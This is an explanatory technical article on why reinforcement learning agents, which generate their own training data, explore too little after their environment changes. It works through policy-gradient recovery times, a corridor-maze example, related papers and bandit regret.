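# How self-generated training data stalls exploration in reinforcement learning after the environment changes

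## How a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program tries something, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, without being given the right answers. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to fine-tune large language models.

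A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, because its actions determine what it observes. This often works well enough while the environment stays the same, but it can cause problems if the environment changes after the agent has settled on one way of doing things. For example, if its usual route to a goal closes, the agent may keep gathering experience around that route, gather almost none about the best new route, and end up using a poor one.

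### The loop

The program is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. At every step the agent is in some *state*, such as a square in a maze or a position on a chessboard. It takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that is often zero until something important happens. One complete run, from a starting state to an end state, is an *episode*, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it. (Many textbooks discount later rewards. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a final reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting makes no difference to where the data come from.)

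The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It usually assigns each action a probability, such as 90% for left and 10% for right. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers inside it. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. The reward may come from a program that checks the final answer, an arrangement called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

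Training is a loop. The policy picks actions, which determine the states the agent reaches and the rewards it receives. A learning rule uses this data to raise the probability of actions that did better than usual. The updated policy then picks the next actions, which produce the next data. A policy's *visitation distribution* is how often the agent visits each state when it follows that policy, and any policy update can shift this distribution.

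The probability of any particular run makes the dependence explicit:

$$p(\text{run}) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The factors $p$ come from the environment and the factors $\pi$ from the policy. If a run requires three actions that each have a probability of 1 in 100 under the policy, it will occur at most about once in a million episodes, however high its return.

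In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described how a program learning Atari games from the screen image affects its own training data. If the program estimates that moving left is best, most of its training samples come from the left-hand side, and they shift to the right if its estimates later favour moving right. Mnih and colleagues warned that this feedback could leave the program's parameters stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge.

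### The contrast with supervised learning

Supervised learning uses a dataset assembled before training begins, such as labeled photographs. If a classifier confuses wolves with dogs, the next pass through the data includes the same wolf photographs, and their labels correct it again. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its data by acting, so if it wrongly rates turning right as bad, it stops turning right and gets no more evidence of its mistake. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) makes the same distinction between a static dataset and data that the agent has recently gathered itself.

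Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, calculated how this affects learning in a task small enough for exact equations. The task has two situations and two actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for the action that fits the situation and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives to the right action. In supervised learning, the learning signal is proportional to $1-p$, so it is strongest when the learner is most wrong. In reinforcement learning on the agent's own samples, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The extra factor $p$ appears because the agent has to try the right action before it can learn from it. At $p = 0.001$, the supervised signal is a thousand times stronger than the reinforcement learning signal.

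Learning in the same task also went through long plateaus, where it almost stopped before picking up again. The plateaus vanished when the learner trained on correct answers, or when the agent acted uniformly at random. Besides self-generated data, shared parameters also contributed to the plateaus, because progress on one of the two situations could set back the other. The task stayed the same throughout training, so it isolates the effect of the loop on a learner that starts out bad, which is a little different from a learner that was good until the environment changed.

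Collecting its own data can also help an agent correct its errors. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) starts with a task that has one step per episode. An agent that overrates an action will take it, see the disappointing reward and lower its estimate, so it collects data where the harmful error is. It seldom takes an action it underrates, so that error goes uncorrected. In longer tasks, even the errors for overrated actions can persist, because many methods estimate the value of a state from their own estimates for the states that follow. The article illustrates this with a branching tree of seven states, in which the agent visits the outermost states least. Errors there persist and carry over into the estimates for earlier states, however often the agent visits them.

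### Search distributions

The *search distribution* is the distribution from which a learner draws what it tries next. In most reinforcement learning it is the policy itself. The term belongs to a neighbouring field, black-box optimisation, where an algorithm can score candidate solutions but knows nothing else about the problem. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, set out a procedure that draws a batch of candidates $z_1, \dots, z_\lambda$ from a distribution $\pi(z \mid \theta)$, scores each with a function $f$, and moves the distribution's parameters $\theta$ towards the better ones. In its plainest form the update is

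$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} f(z_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z_k \mid \theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Put actions in place of $z$ and returns in place of $f$, and this is essentially the basic *policy gradient* update of reinforcement learning. The sum runs only over candidates that the algorithm actually drew. A wonderful candidate that never came up contributes nothing.

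Evolution strategies can sample whole sets of parameters instead of single actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes how to do this for a language model by making many copies, adding random noise to each copy's parameters, scoring the copies, and averaging the perturbations with weights that depend on the scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with models of billions of parameters. Each perturbed copy is a complete policy, which may help when a better solution needs several coordinated changes.

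But the loop remains in natural evolution strategies, which draw candidates from a search distribution and use their scores to adjust it. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) treats this continual adjustment as a defining feature of the family. Wierstra and colleagues note that the distribution must narrow for the algorithm to locate an optimum precisely. Once it has narrowed around the old optimum, it produces very few candidates near a distant new one.

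### Old data, and the critic

An *on-policy* method learns only from data that the current policy produces, while an *off-policy* method can also learn from data produced by earlier or other policies, including human demonstrations. An agent can therefore learn from data it did not produce. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) pairs an active agent, which acts and learns as usual, with a passive agent, which learns only from the active agent's data.

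Most off-policy agents store past experience in a *replay buffer*. In training runs of ten million frames, Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million and updated the network on random samples from them. This breaks up the correlation between consecutive samples and dampens the feedback loop. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses the second benefit, because without the buffer the network trains on too many samples from one area while other parts of the state space remain unexplored.

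However, a buffer can only replay what some policy has already done. If the agent has never walked down a corridor, the buffer holds no data about it. After the environment changes, the buffer also still contains successful trips along a route that no longer works, and it keeps supplying them until newer experience replaces them.

Many on-policy methods use a *critic* instead, which is a learned estimate of the expected return, and compare each outcome with it. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. If the critic predicts a return of 1.0 and the agent gets 0.3, the estimated advantage is −0.7 and the learning rule makes the action less likely. If the critic predicts 0, the same return gives an estimated advantage of 0.3 and the learning rule makes the action more likely.

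### Where variety comes from

An agent that always took the best-looking action would soon stop learning about the others, so designers add some randomness. The simplest method, *ε-greedy*, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there. This schedule puts most of the exploration at the start, which makes sense if the environment won't change.

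A *softmax policy* turns adjustable scores, or *logits*, into probabilities. With logits $l_a$, the probability of action $a$ is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{l_{a'}}}$$

None of these probabilities is exactly zero, but some can be tiny. *Reinforcement Learning* compares the two recipes for a choice between two actions, with ε at 0.1 and with the estimated rewards serving as logits:

| Estimated rewards | Chance of the weaker action, ε-greedy | Chance of the weaker action, softmax |
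| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.90 and 5.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4.00 and 6.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 and 9.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The last entry is actually about 0.0003. Softmax sampling often varies its choice among actions with similar estimated values, but rarely tries an action whose estimate is far below the best. This is sensible if the estimates are right, but if they are years out of date, the softmax agent has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding out on each visit, compared with 1 in 20 for the ε-greedy agent.

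A third device uses *policy entropy*, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely actions and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split. An *entropy bonus* adds a small multiple of this quantity to what the agent maximises, which rewards it for keeping some variety in its actions. The usual version applies only in states the agent visits, so it has little direct effect on its behaviour in states the agent never reaches. *Forced exploration* is a cruder method in which the agent tries actions on a schedule, whatever their estimated value.

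### A corridor closes

In an example maze, an old corridor leads from a junction at the start to the goal, and the agent has learned to take it almost every time. Then a barrier closes the corridor near its far end. A side door next to the barrier opens onto a long detour, and a good new corridor begins at the starting junction.

| Route | Where the agent must choose it | Return before | Return after |
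| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old corridor | Start junction | 1.0 | 0 |
| Side door | At the barrier | not available | 0.3 |
| New corridor | Start junction | not available | 0.9 |

The agent will probably find the side door before the new corridor, although the new corridor is worth three times as much. Its policy at the junction still favours the old corridor, so in nearly every episode it walks down to the barrier. It cannot get past, so it keeps choosing actions there until the episode ends, and each one is another chance to go through the side door by chance. At the junction it chooses only once per episode, and its long success with the old corridor has left the alternatives with very little probability.

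Finding the door then makes the new corridor harder to find. After many failures, the critic predicts a return of about 0, so a return of 0.3 is clearly better than predicted. A method that credits the whole episode then makes every action in it more likely, including the turn into the old corridor at the junction.

The agent may now be at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves although a very different policy is better. Whether it is depends on how often the agent reaches the goal after an occasional turn into the new corridor. Suppose it does so with probability $q$ and otherwise earns nothing. The turn is then worth $0.9q$ on average, which beats 0.3 only if $q$ is above one third. If $q$ is lower, the agent will learn to turn in less often, which is correct given its present skills. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that policy gradient methods provably converge to a local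 optimum for many common kinds of policy, but that optimum may be a poor one.

An *exploration stall* can occur under weaker conditions than this. It is a state in which an agent samples better behaviour so rarely that learning practically stops. When $q = 1$, every visit to the new corridor succeeds, and any small shift towards it would raise the expected reward. But if the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of taking that turn in each episode, it still waits a million episodes, on average, for its first good example.

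How soon the agent notices a change depends on the kind of change. With a *closed path*, the old route stops working, and the failure appears in the agent's data on the next trip because the agent expected 1.0 and got 0. With an *opened shortcut*, a better route appears while the old one still works. Returns stay the same and the critic's predictions remain accurate, so the agent's data contain no sign of the improvement unless it happens to try the new route.

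Balloch's test environments are small grid worlds with doors and keys. If a door that used to be open is now locked, the old policy will probably fail. If a locked door is now open, an agent that does not explore may go on fetching a key it no longer needs. Balloch sorts changes by whether the best solution becomes longer (a "barrier"), shorter (a "shortcut") or stays the same length (a "delta"), as when a door needs a different key. For the agent's training data, the length of the solution matters less than whether the old behaviour still earns reward. In this respect a changed key is like a newly locked door, since the old behaviour will probably fail in both cases.

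At first, the change in the corridor maze is a closed path, which the agent notices when it hits the barrier. Once the agent has settled on the side door, its return is a steady 0.3 and its critic expects 0.3, so its return no longer reveals the change. From then on, the new corridor is an opened shortcut for this agent. Dyna-Q, a well-known maze-learning program, failed to discover this kind of change.

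## Theory: how slowly a settled policy learns about a better route

A short calculation shows that, in the simplest case, the time a policy-gradient agent needs to switch to a better route after a change is proportional to how long it trained before the change. Training lowers the probability of every route except the usual one, and a softmax policy learns slowly about low-probability actions, even if the agent calculates its updates exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

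### The policy gradient, factor by factor

The *policy gradient theorem* is a formula for the direction in which small changes to a policy's parameters $\theta$ raise the expected return fastest. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give it in this form:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\,Q(s,a)$$

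Here $V$ is the expected return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d(s)$ is the visitation distribution (with later visits discounted), and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. If the policy is a softmax with a separate logit $l_{s,a}$ for every action in every state, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial l_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

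where $A$ is the advantage. The push on an action is therefore its advantage, times the probability that the agent chooses it, times how often the agent visits the state.

A change in the environment can alter the advantage at once. In the corridor maze, the advantage of the new corridor at the starting junction jumps from about −1 to about 0.9. But the policy hasn't changed yet, so if it gives the new corridor a probability of 0.001, the push is only a thousandth of the advantage. Further along the new route, the visitation weight is also tiny. If the new corridor contains a second junction, the agent reaches it once in a thousand episodes, and an action there with a probability of 0.001 gets a combined weight of one in a million.

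(Many programs leave out the discounting when they count visits, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. This shifts weight between the states the agent visits, but a state that never turns up in the data still gets none.)

### Recovery time with two routes

Take a single junction with two routes. Let $p$ be the probability of the new route and $D$ the amount by which its return exceeds that of the old route. The policy's average return is then $pD$ above the old route's, so the new route has an advantage of $(1-p)D$ and the old route one of $-pD$. Multiplying each advantage by the probability of its route shows that the new route's logit rises at rate $p(1-p)D$ and the old route's falls at the same rate. The gap $z$ between the two logits changes at

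$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2p(1-p)D$$

In a softmax policy with two actions, $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of change in the gap, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2D$$

Time $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.1, 500 units of time are 5,000 updates. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) finds the same drift in the logit gap for a continuous-time model of a learner with noisy rewards.

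The probability $p$ appears squared because one factor comes from the policy gradient and the other from the softmax, where a given shift in the logits barely changes a probability that is already tiny.

Before the change, the new route is worse by $D$, so $p$ falls. While $p$ is small it falls at about $2Dp^2$, which means that $1/p$ grows by $2D$ per unit of time. After training for time $T$ from even odds,

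$$p \approx \frac{1}{2DT}$$

This agrees with a theorem by Wang and colleagues that, for one state and two actions, the shortfall in return approaches $1/(2\eta n)$ after $n$ updates with step size $\eta$. Here the shortfall is $pD$ and $T = \eta n$, so the two expressions for $p$ are the same.

Now let the routes swap rank, with the new route better by $D'$. The logit gap retraces its path in the opposite direction, at a speed that differs only by the factor $D'/D$. Even odds return after

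$$T_{\text{recovery}} = T\,\frac{D}{D'}$$

With $D=1$ and $T=500$, the old training leaves $p$ at about 0.001. Recovery then takes another 500 units of time if $D'=1$, and 5,000 if $D'=0.1$. The smaller gap could arise when a shortcut opens that returns 1.1 while the old route still returns 1.0.

Almost all of this time passes before there is anything to see:

| Time since the change ($D'=1$) | Probability of the new route |
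| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 250 | 0.20% |
| 450 | 1.1% |
| 495 | 13% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 505 | 87% |

Raising the probability of taking the better route from 0.1% to 0.2% takes half of the recovery time. Someone who ended the run at 450 would probably conclude that the agent had stopped learning.

The last stretch of training before the change is also a bad bargain. If the agent trains for 5,000 units instead of 500, its expected return in the old environment goes from 0.999 to 0.9999, and its recovery time goes up tenfold. In an environment that never changes, picking inferior actions less and less often is what a good learner does, and *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) lists this among the contrasts with learning in a changing one. (An entropy bonus would keep $p$ from falling indefinitely. Agents that learn action values don't have this particular throttle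 on their updates, although they too have to try a route to learn about it.)

This is consistent with the proofs that softmax policy gradient eventually finds the best policy. Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients and a single state, the shortfall after $n$ updates is at most $1/(c^2 n)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability of the best action during training. With $c = 0.001$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound doesn't fall below 1, the largest possible shortfall, until after the first million updates.

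### Natural gradients, and waiting for the first try

A *natural policy gradient* rescales the update to account for how the parameters affect the policy. For a softmax policy with separate logits, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that the rescaled update moves each logit in proportion to its action's advantage, without either weight. With two routes, the logit gap then closes at a constant rate $D'$, so an agent that starts at $p = 0.001$ gets back to even odds after $6.9/D'$ units of time, instead of about $500/D'$.

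However, the natural gradient also keeps learning from slowing down during the old training. After 500 units with $D=1$, the logit gap is 500 and the probability of the new route is about $10^{-217}$. Getting back takes $T\,D/D'$, as before. The natural gradient is much faster from a given probability, but an agent that has used it all along starts from a far lower one.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares softmax policy gradient with Hedge in a game where the opponent changes its play partway through. Hedge adds each action's payoff to its logit, which here amounts to a natural gradient. The game is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the learner wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees what each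 choice would have earned in every round, so it doesn't need to explore. Its *regret* is the amount by which its total falls short of the best single action in hindsight. Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant as the games got longer, but the regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of the length, even when its step size was tuned for each length.

Regret makes Hedge look more adaptable than it is, though. If heads wins the first 40 rounds of a 100-round game and tails wins the rest, Hedge returns to even odds only around round 80, once tails has cancelled the lead heads built up. Hedge wins about 40 points, loses about 40 and then wins about 20. Always playing tails also gives a total of 20, so the regret is close to zero. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows the delay more directly, in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that change every 3,000 iterations.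 Hedge and a related method slowed down markedly after each change. Both depend on averages over all past play, so the bias from before a change shrinks to $1/(n+1)$ of its size only after $n$ times as many steps as came before the change.

An agent that learns from samples also gets no information about the new route's return until it takes that route. At $p=0.001$, the first try takes 1,000 episodes on average, regardless of how the update rule uses the result.

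The natural gradient can change the policy drastically after a single try of the new route. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) analyses a sampled version that divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. With a step size of 0.1, one try of the new route at $p=0.001$ with a return of 0.9 raises its logit by 90, which makes the route all but certain from then on. The same happens to a merely acceptable action if it is sampled first. In a fixed environment with positive rewards, Mei and colleagues proved that the exact natural gradient converges to the best action exponentially fast, whereas the sampled version has a positive probability of settling permanently on any of the actions. Plain softmax policy gradient is slower but does converge to the best action.

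The factor $p$ that slows recovery also protects a sampled learner from these jumps. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this factor cancels the division by $p$ in the plain softmax update. An update without the factor keeps the division and is much noisier as a result.

### Why failure alone helps so little

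When a path closes, the agent at least detects the change, and the learning rule makes the old route less likely. One might hope that this would soon make the alternatives more likely.

Suppose the agent takes the old route and the return falls short of the critic's prediction by $s$. For the action that the agent took, the softmax update is proportional to one minus its probability, which is just $p$. With step size $\eta$, the old route's logit falls by $\eta p s$, the new route's rises by the same amount, and the gap moves by

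$$\Delta z = 2\,\eta\,p\,s$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $p=0.001$ and $s=1$, this is 0.0002. The surprise shrinks as the critic learns to predict failure. If the critic corrects a tenth of its remaining error in each episode, the surprise falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 and so on, and sums to 10 over all the failures. The total shift is therefore about 0.002, which raises the probability of the new route from 0.1% to 0.1002%. Even odds would require a shift of 6.9.

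A critic that never adjusted would keep pushing the agent off the old route, and the agent would reach even odds after about 5,000 episodes. In expectation, though, the critic's prediction affects only which episodes supply the push at a given $p$, not the total, so this is no reason to prefer a bad critic. If the critic predicts 1.0, the push comes from the many failures on the old route. Once it predicts 0, failures contribute nothing, and the push comes entirely from the rare episodes in which the agent takes the new route. In the corridor maze, the first such episode shifts the gap by about 0.18 and raises the probability of taking the new route from 0.1% to 0.12%.

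### The corridor maze in numbers

Assume that the agent's old training has left the new corridor with a probability of 0.1% at the starting junction, and that at the barrier each choice has a 0.1% chance of being the side door. Assume also that the agent makes 50 choices at the barrier before the episode ends. Its chance of going through the door in a given episode is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

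compared with 0.1% for the new corridor. The agent will find the door first with a probability of about 98%.

The agent will also learn to take the door faster than the new corridor. While $p$ is small, the chance of getting through the door in an episode is about $50p$, so any increase in $p$ raises that chance by 50 times as much. The door's return of 0.3 is only a third of the corridor's 0.9, so the push toward the door is about 17 times as strong as the push toward the corridor. If everything else at the barrier counts as a single action and the step size is 0.1, the agent needs roughly 330 episodes to learn to take the door, and would need about 5,600 to reach a 50% chance of taking the new corridor.

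Once the agent goes through the door reliably, the new corridor is better by only 0.6 instead of 0.9, so the 5,600 episodes become about 8,400. The turn into the old corridor also receives extra credit when the door yields a reward, but this has a smaller effect. It moves the logit gap at the junction by about 0.00006 per episode at first and fades as the critic learns to predict 0.3.

Those figures assume that the agent reaches the goal every time it enters the new corridor. If it succeeds only one time in five, because the corridor has turns it hasn't learned yet, entering is worth 0.18 on average. Before the agent learns to use the door, this is better than the 0 it gets at the barrier, so the updates slowly push it towards the new corridor. Afterwards, it is worse than the 0.3 the agent gets by using the door, so the agent enters the corridor even less often, doesn't learn the turns that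 would make it worthwhile, and stays at the local optimum.

### Bad alternatives make a settled policy harder to leave

A junction usually offers more than two choices, and the extra ones slow down recovery even if they are useless. Hennes and colleagues gave the learner in matching pennies a third action that always forfeits the round. The learner's regret then grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed constant.

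The calculation for two routes extends to $K$ actions. If all but one are equally bad, then by the theorem of Wang and colleagues each bad action has a probability of about $1/(KDT)$ after training for time $T$. When one of the bad actions becomes the best and the others are no worse than the old favourite, recovery takes $K/2$ times as long as it does with two actions, or 1.5 times as long for three actions. In matching pennies, the old training took up 40% of the rounds, so getting back to even odds takes about 60%, which is all the rounds that are left.

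The situation is worse if some alternatives are inferior to the settled action. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. (A "corner" is a policy that takes one action almost every time.) Inferior actions pull the policy's average return below that of the settled action, which gives the settled action a small positive advantage. Because its probability is close to 1, its logit rises at almost the full rate. The best action has a larger advantage, but its tiny probability slows the rise of its logit, so it can become less likely relative to the settled action.

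For three actions with returns $r_1 > r_2 > r_3$ and a policy that has settled on the second, the best action gains on the settled one only if

$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)} \ge \frac{r_2 - r_3}{2(r_1 - r_2)}$$

In the corridor maze, this trap appears when the agent learns the side door. Until then, the old corridor returns 0, the same as a dead end. Afterwards it returns 0.3, and the new corridor gains on it only if the new corridor's probability is at least a quarter of the dead ends' combined probability. With one dead end at a probability of 0.1%, the new corridor gains. With five such dead ends, the old corridor extends its lead at first, even though the new one returns three times as much.

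Mei and Osband's main example is similar. Three actions return 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, as if the reward for its most likely action had just dropped. Plain policy gradient with exact gradients moves towards the action that returns 0.9, because it is five times as likely as the best one, and then takes over 7,000 iterations to move away from it. When Mei and colleagues swapped the 1% and the 5% in their 2020 paper, the policy converged quickly. How long the agent is stuck can therefore depend on which of two good alternatives happened to be slightly more likely when the environment changed.

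In a second simulation, Mei and Osband included a third action that earned nothing and shrank the gap between the two best actions from 0.5 to 0.01. As the gap shrank, recovery time grew faster than $1/D'$, which is how it scales with only two actions.

Sampling noise can also push a policy into a corner, where it almost always takes the same action. Lattimore constructed a problem with two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones, in which policy gradient effectively settles on one of the good actions at random while it is still eliminating the bad ones. It avoids this only if the step size is on the order of the squared gap in average reward between the two good actions. For a gap of 0.1, the step size must be around 0.01, so a recovery time of 5,000 units takes 500,000 updates. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled method converges with any constant step size, but also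 reports that larger steps can leave it near a poor corner for long periods, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Delightful Policy Gradient

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, proposed a small change to the update. The *surprisal* of an action is the negative logarithm of its probability, and its "delight" is the advantage multiplied by the surprisal. The method multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a gate between 0 and 1:

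$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A\,\cdot\,(-\log \pi)}}$$

The gate gives rare successes more weight than routine actions, and rare failures much less. For actions that the agent takes nearly every time, the gate is about 0.5. An action with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. If it does better than average by 0.9, the gate is 0.998, so the success counts almost in full. If it does worse than average by 0.3, the gate is 0.11.

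This removes the trap that inferior actions create. From the start at 1%, 5% and 94%, the modified method escaped far faster than plain policy gradient. Mei and Osband also studied a limiting version that drops every action with a negative advantage, and proved that its escape time from near a corner is at most

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{\pi(j)}{\pi(1)}$$

where $j$ is the settled action, $\Delta$ is the gap between it and the best action, and $\varepsilon$ is the total starting probability of all the actions other than $j$. (More precisely, by that time the policy has either given the best action at least as much probability as $j$ or left the region to which the proof applies.)

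Mei and Osband describe this as an exponential improvement, since the bound is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities. But the bound also contains $1/\varepsilon$, and at a junction with only two routes $\varepsilon$ is the same as $p$. There are then no inferior actions to remove, and with exact gradients the logit gap still closes at about $2pD'$, as with plain policy gradient. So the method does little to fix the slow learning caused by a small $p$. It also can't reweight a success that the agent hasn't had yet, so a sampled learner still waits about $1/p$ episodes for its first try.

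### When one network makes all the choices

The calculations so far give each state its own logits. In a neural network, the same parameters affect the policy in many states, so the policy can learn about the better route faster or slower than calculated.

Mei and Osband tested recovery in a network that classifies handwritten digits and is told only whether each answer was right. They first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then gave it 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. With plain policy gradient, the final error rate rose steadily with the length of the first phase, as the two-route calculation predicts. With the delightful version, the final error rate stayed flat regardless of how long the first phase lasted.

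The second result is better than the two-route analysis suggests. One likely reason is that a network that answers "7" to everything is already right about the sevens. Osband shows that plain policy gradient weights each image by the probability of its correct answer, so the images that the network already gets right dominate the update, and the gate partly evens this out. The experiment's setup also made learning somewhat easier for both methods. Its baseline was the network's own confidence rather than a learned critic, so failures probably stayed well below the baseline while the network still gave its wrong answer a high probability. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales its steps, which can compensate for small gradients.

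Shared parameters can also make the modified method fail outright. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, a single parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally likely states. The action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in the other, so the agent should never take it. Plain policy gradient learns this. The limiting version of the delightful method discards the losses as rare failures and settles at a probability of 1/11, for an average return of about −4 instead of 0. The ordinary version of the delightful method settles at a probability near 0.116. Ignoring rare failures can help a policy escape a corner, but it is dangerous if some of those failures are catastrophic.

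Schaul and colleagues worked out how shared parameters interact with self-generated data in their task with two situations and two actions. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the right action in each situation, and let $g_i = J_i(1-J_i)$ be the learning signal in situation $i$. Under exact policy gradient,

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

The first term is the two-route rate with $D=1$. The second is the interference from the other situation. When $J_2$ is 0.5 and rising, $J_1$ falls if it is below about 0.15, so the agent gets worse at the skill it has barely begun to learn. By the time the agent has learned the other skill and the interference stops, $J_1$ may be so small that its own squared factor makes it grow slowly. Schaul and colleagues call this *ray interference*.

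In the simulations, about 20% of the runs that began with low performance went through a plateau on which learning slowed to a rate of $10^{-5}$ or less. With eight situations, the agent tended to learn the later skills one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before. Supervised training, uniformly random behaviour and separate parameters for each situation each eliminated the plateaus.

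A small amount of random behaviour should help too. Schaul and colleagues note that with 10% random actions, the learning signal no longer vanishes when performance is at zero. For two actions and $p=0.001$, the agent tries the right one about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. If the learning rule uses those samples at full weight, the signal is about 50 times as strong. If it instead down-weights them because the policy itself would rarely have produced them, the average signal returns to its old size, but the agent still gets its first example much sooner.

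### Routes that need many correct choices

If a better route requires a series of unfamiliar choices, the visitation weight becomes the main obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of $H+2$ states, in which each state along the way has four actions and the only reward is at the far end. If a policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state and the chain is long enough, the gradient is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$, even though the policy is far from optimal. With $H=600$, that is less than $10^{-71}$. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so optimisation methods that use the curvature don't help.

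The agent learns slowly here because it almost never reaches the states where it could learn from the reward. This can happen even when the policy hasn't settled and spreads its choices almost evenly. The softmax isn't the cause, since the policy's parameters are the probabilities themselves. Agarwal and colleagues measure the problem with a *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the learner starts there. Their convergence guarantees for ordinary policy gradient methods get worse as the coefficient grows. It can be infinite in the chain, where every episode starts in the same place, but it stays moderate if episodes start all over the state space.

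Good coverage isn't always enough, however. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, gave the learner exact gradients, starting states spread evenly over the whole environment, and an initial policy with no preferences. They then built a chain-like environment, with at most three actions per state, in which the number of updates needed to come within 0.07 of the best average return is at least

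$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The exponent grows exponentially with the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The delay grows along the chain, because the number of updates each main state needs is at least roughly the number needed by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first two states need 1,000 updates each, the next two need about 32,000 each, the next two about 5.6 million, and the two after those about 13 billion. The environment is fixed during training, but when the agent chooses an action in one state, its own policy in the other states is effectively part of the environment. An action may look bad while the policy elsewhere is poor, then become the best one once that policy improves. By then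 its probability may be very low, as it is for a better route that opens late.

These worst cases apply to one family of learning rules, and Li and colleagues designed them to be as hard as possible. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the chain isn't hard for every algorithm. Methods that explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, learn it from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

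## Theory: what it costs any learner to notice a change

Some algorithms can avoid most of the delay that softmax policy gradient has after a change. To do so, they have to keep trying options that look worse, which reduces their reward even if nothing ever changes. For any algorithm, the worst-case loss grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of the length of the run.

### Bandits and regret

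Most of the theory concerns the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The corridor maze becomes a bandit if each route counts as a single choice at the starting junction.

In a *piecewise-stationary* bandit, the average payoffs stay fixed except at unknown times, called breakpoints, when they change abruptly. *Regret* here is the total amount the learner loses compared with taking the best option in every round. This is a stricter standard than in the matching-pennies game, where the learner was compared with the best single action for the whole game.

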